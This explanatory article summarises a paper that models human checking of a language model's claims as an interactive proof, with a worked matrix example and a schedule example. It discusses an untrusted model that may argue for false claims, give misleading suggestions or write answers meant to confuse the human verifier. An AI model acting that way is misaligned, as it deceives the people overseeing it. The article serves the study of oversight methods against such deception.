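Votes and audits both leave people to decide whether an argument is convincing. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyzes a procedure that gives no weight to persuasion alone. An interactive proof is a method from complexity theory in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier. Here the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person. There is no opponent, so the setting is closer to consultancy than to debate.

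The person asks for details and carries out checks. They reject the claim if any check fails, and can accept it only if enough checks pass within a fixed number of rounds. A check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, whatever the model outputs.

Let q be the highest chance that a correctly executed check passes a false claim, and c the lowest chance that the person executes it correctly. Allowing for human error, the chance that a false claim passes is at most

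q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the largest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. Zhang and colleagues prove two bounds:

P(accept a false claim) ≤ δ

P(accept a true claim) ≥ (a₁c₁) × (a₂c₂) × … × (aₖcₖ).

In the second bound, k is the number of rounds needed, and a is the lowest chance that an honest model answers a request adequately. The first bound holds for every strategy the model could use. If the claim is false, each check either multiplies the evidence by 1/q̄, with a chance of at most q̄, or reduces it to zero. The evidence therefore does not grow on average, and since it starts at 1, its chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

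For example, a quick randomized test can check the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers), and a wrong product fails it at least half the time. If the person running the test does so correctly 95% of the time, a wrong product passes with probability at most q̄ = 0.525. Requiring five passes then keeps the chance of accepting a wrong product below δ = 5%. If an honest model also answers adequately 98% of the time, the person accepts a true claim with a probability of at least (0.98 × 0.95)⁵, or 70%. Reducing δ to 1% takes eight tests and lowers this guarantee to 56%, because each extra test is another chance for the person or the model to make an honest mistake.

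The method works much less well when an error is confined to one place. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organizer checks randomly chosen requirements, such as whether a speaker is free at a given time. If the schedule violates one of 20 requirements, each random check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the problem. Even an organizer who never errs needs 59 passed checks to reach δ = 5%, whereas checking the whole list would take 20. A debate opponent who knows where the error is can reduce this to one check, but in an obfuscated argument the opponent does not know where it is.

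Language models can still help without having any say in the verdict. They could flag entries that look suspicious, as long as the person makes random checks with a probability fixed in advance. If only half of the checks in the matrix example are random, and the suggested checks catch nothing, the person needs 12 passed checks instead of five. Misleading suggestions waste time but cannot raise the chance of accepting a false claim above δ.

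Zhang and colleagues allow a model to carry out the checks itself only if there is a known limit on its chance of passing a false claim, whatever strategy the prover uses. High average accuracy on a benchmark does not establish such a limit. A program that checks formal proofs can meet the requirement, at least for claims that someone has translated correctly into its language.

When the reader is a person, the value of c must likewise hold after every possible response from the model, including responses written to confuse the reader, and it will probably fall as the reader gets tired. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judgments varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Their own simulations used a second language model as the verifier. It rejected most of the deliberately wrong answers in two stress tests,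 but the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the others only for some tasks and pairs of models. No person took part, so the simulations provide no estimate of c.
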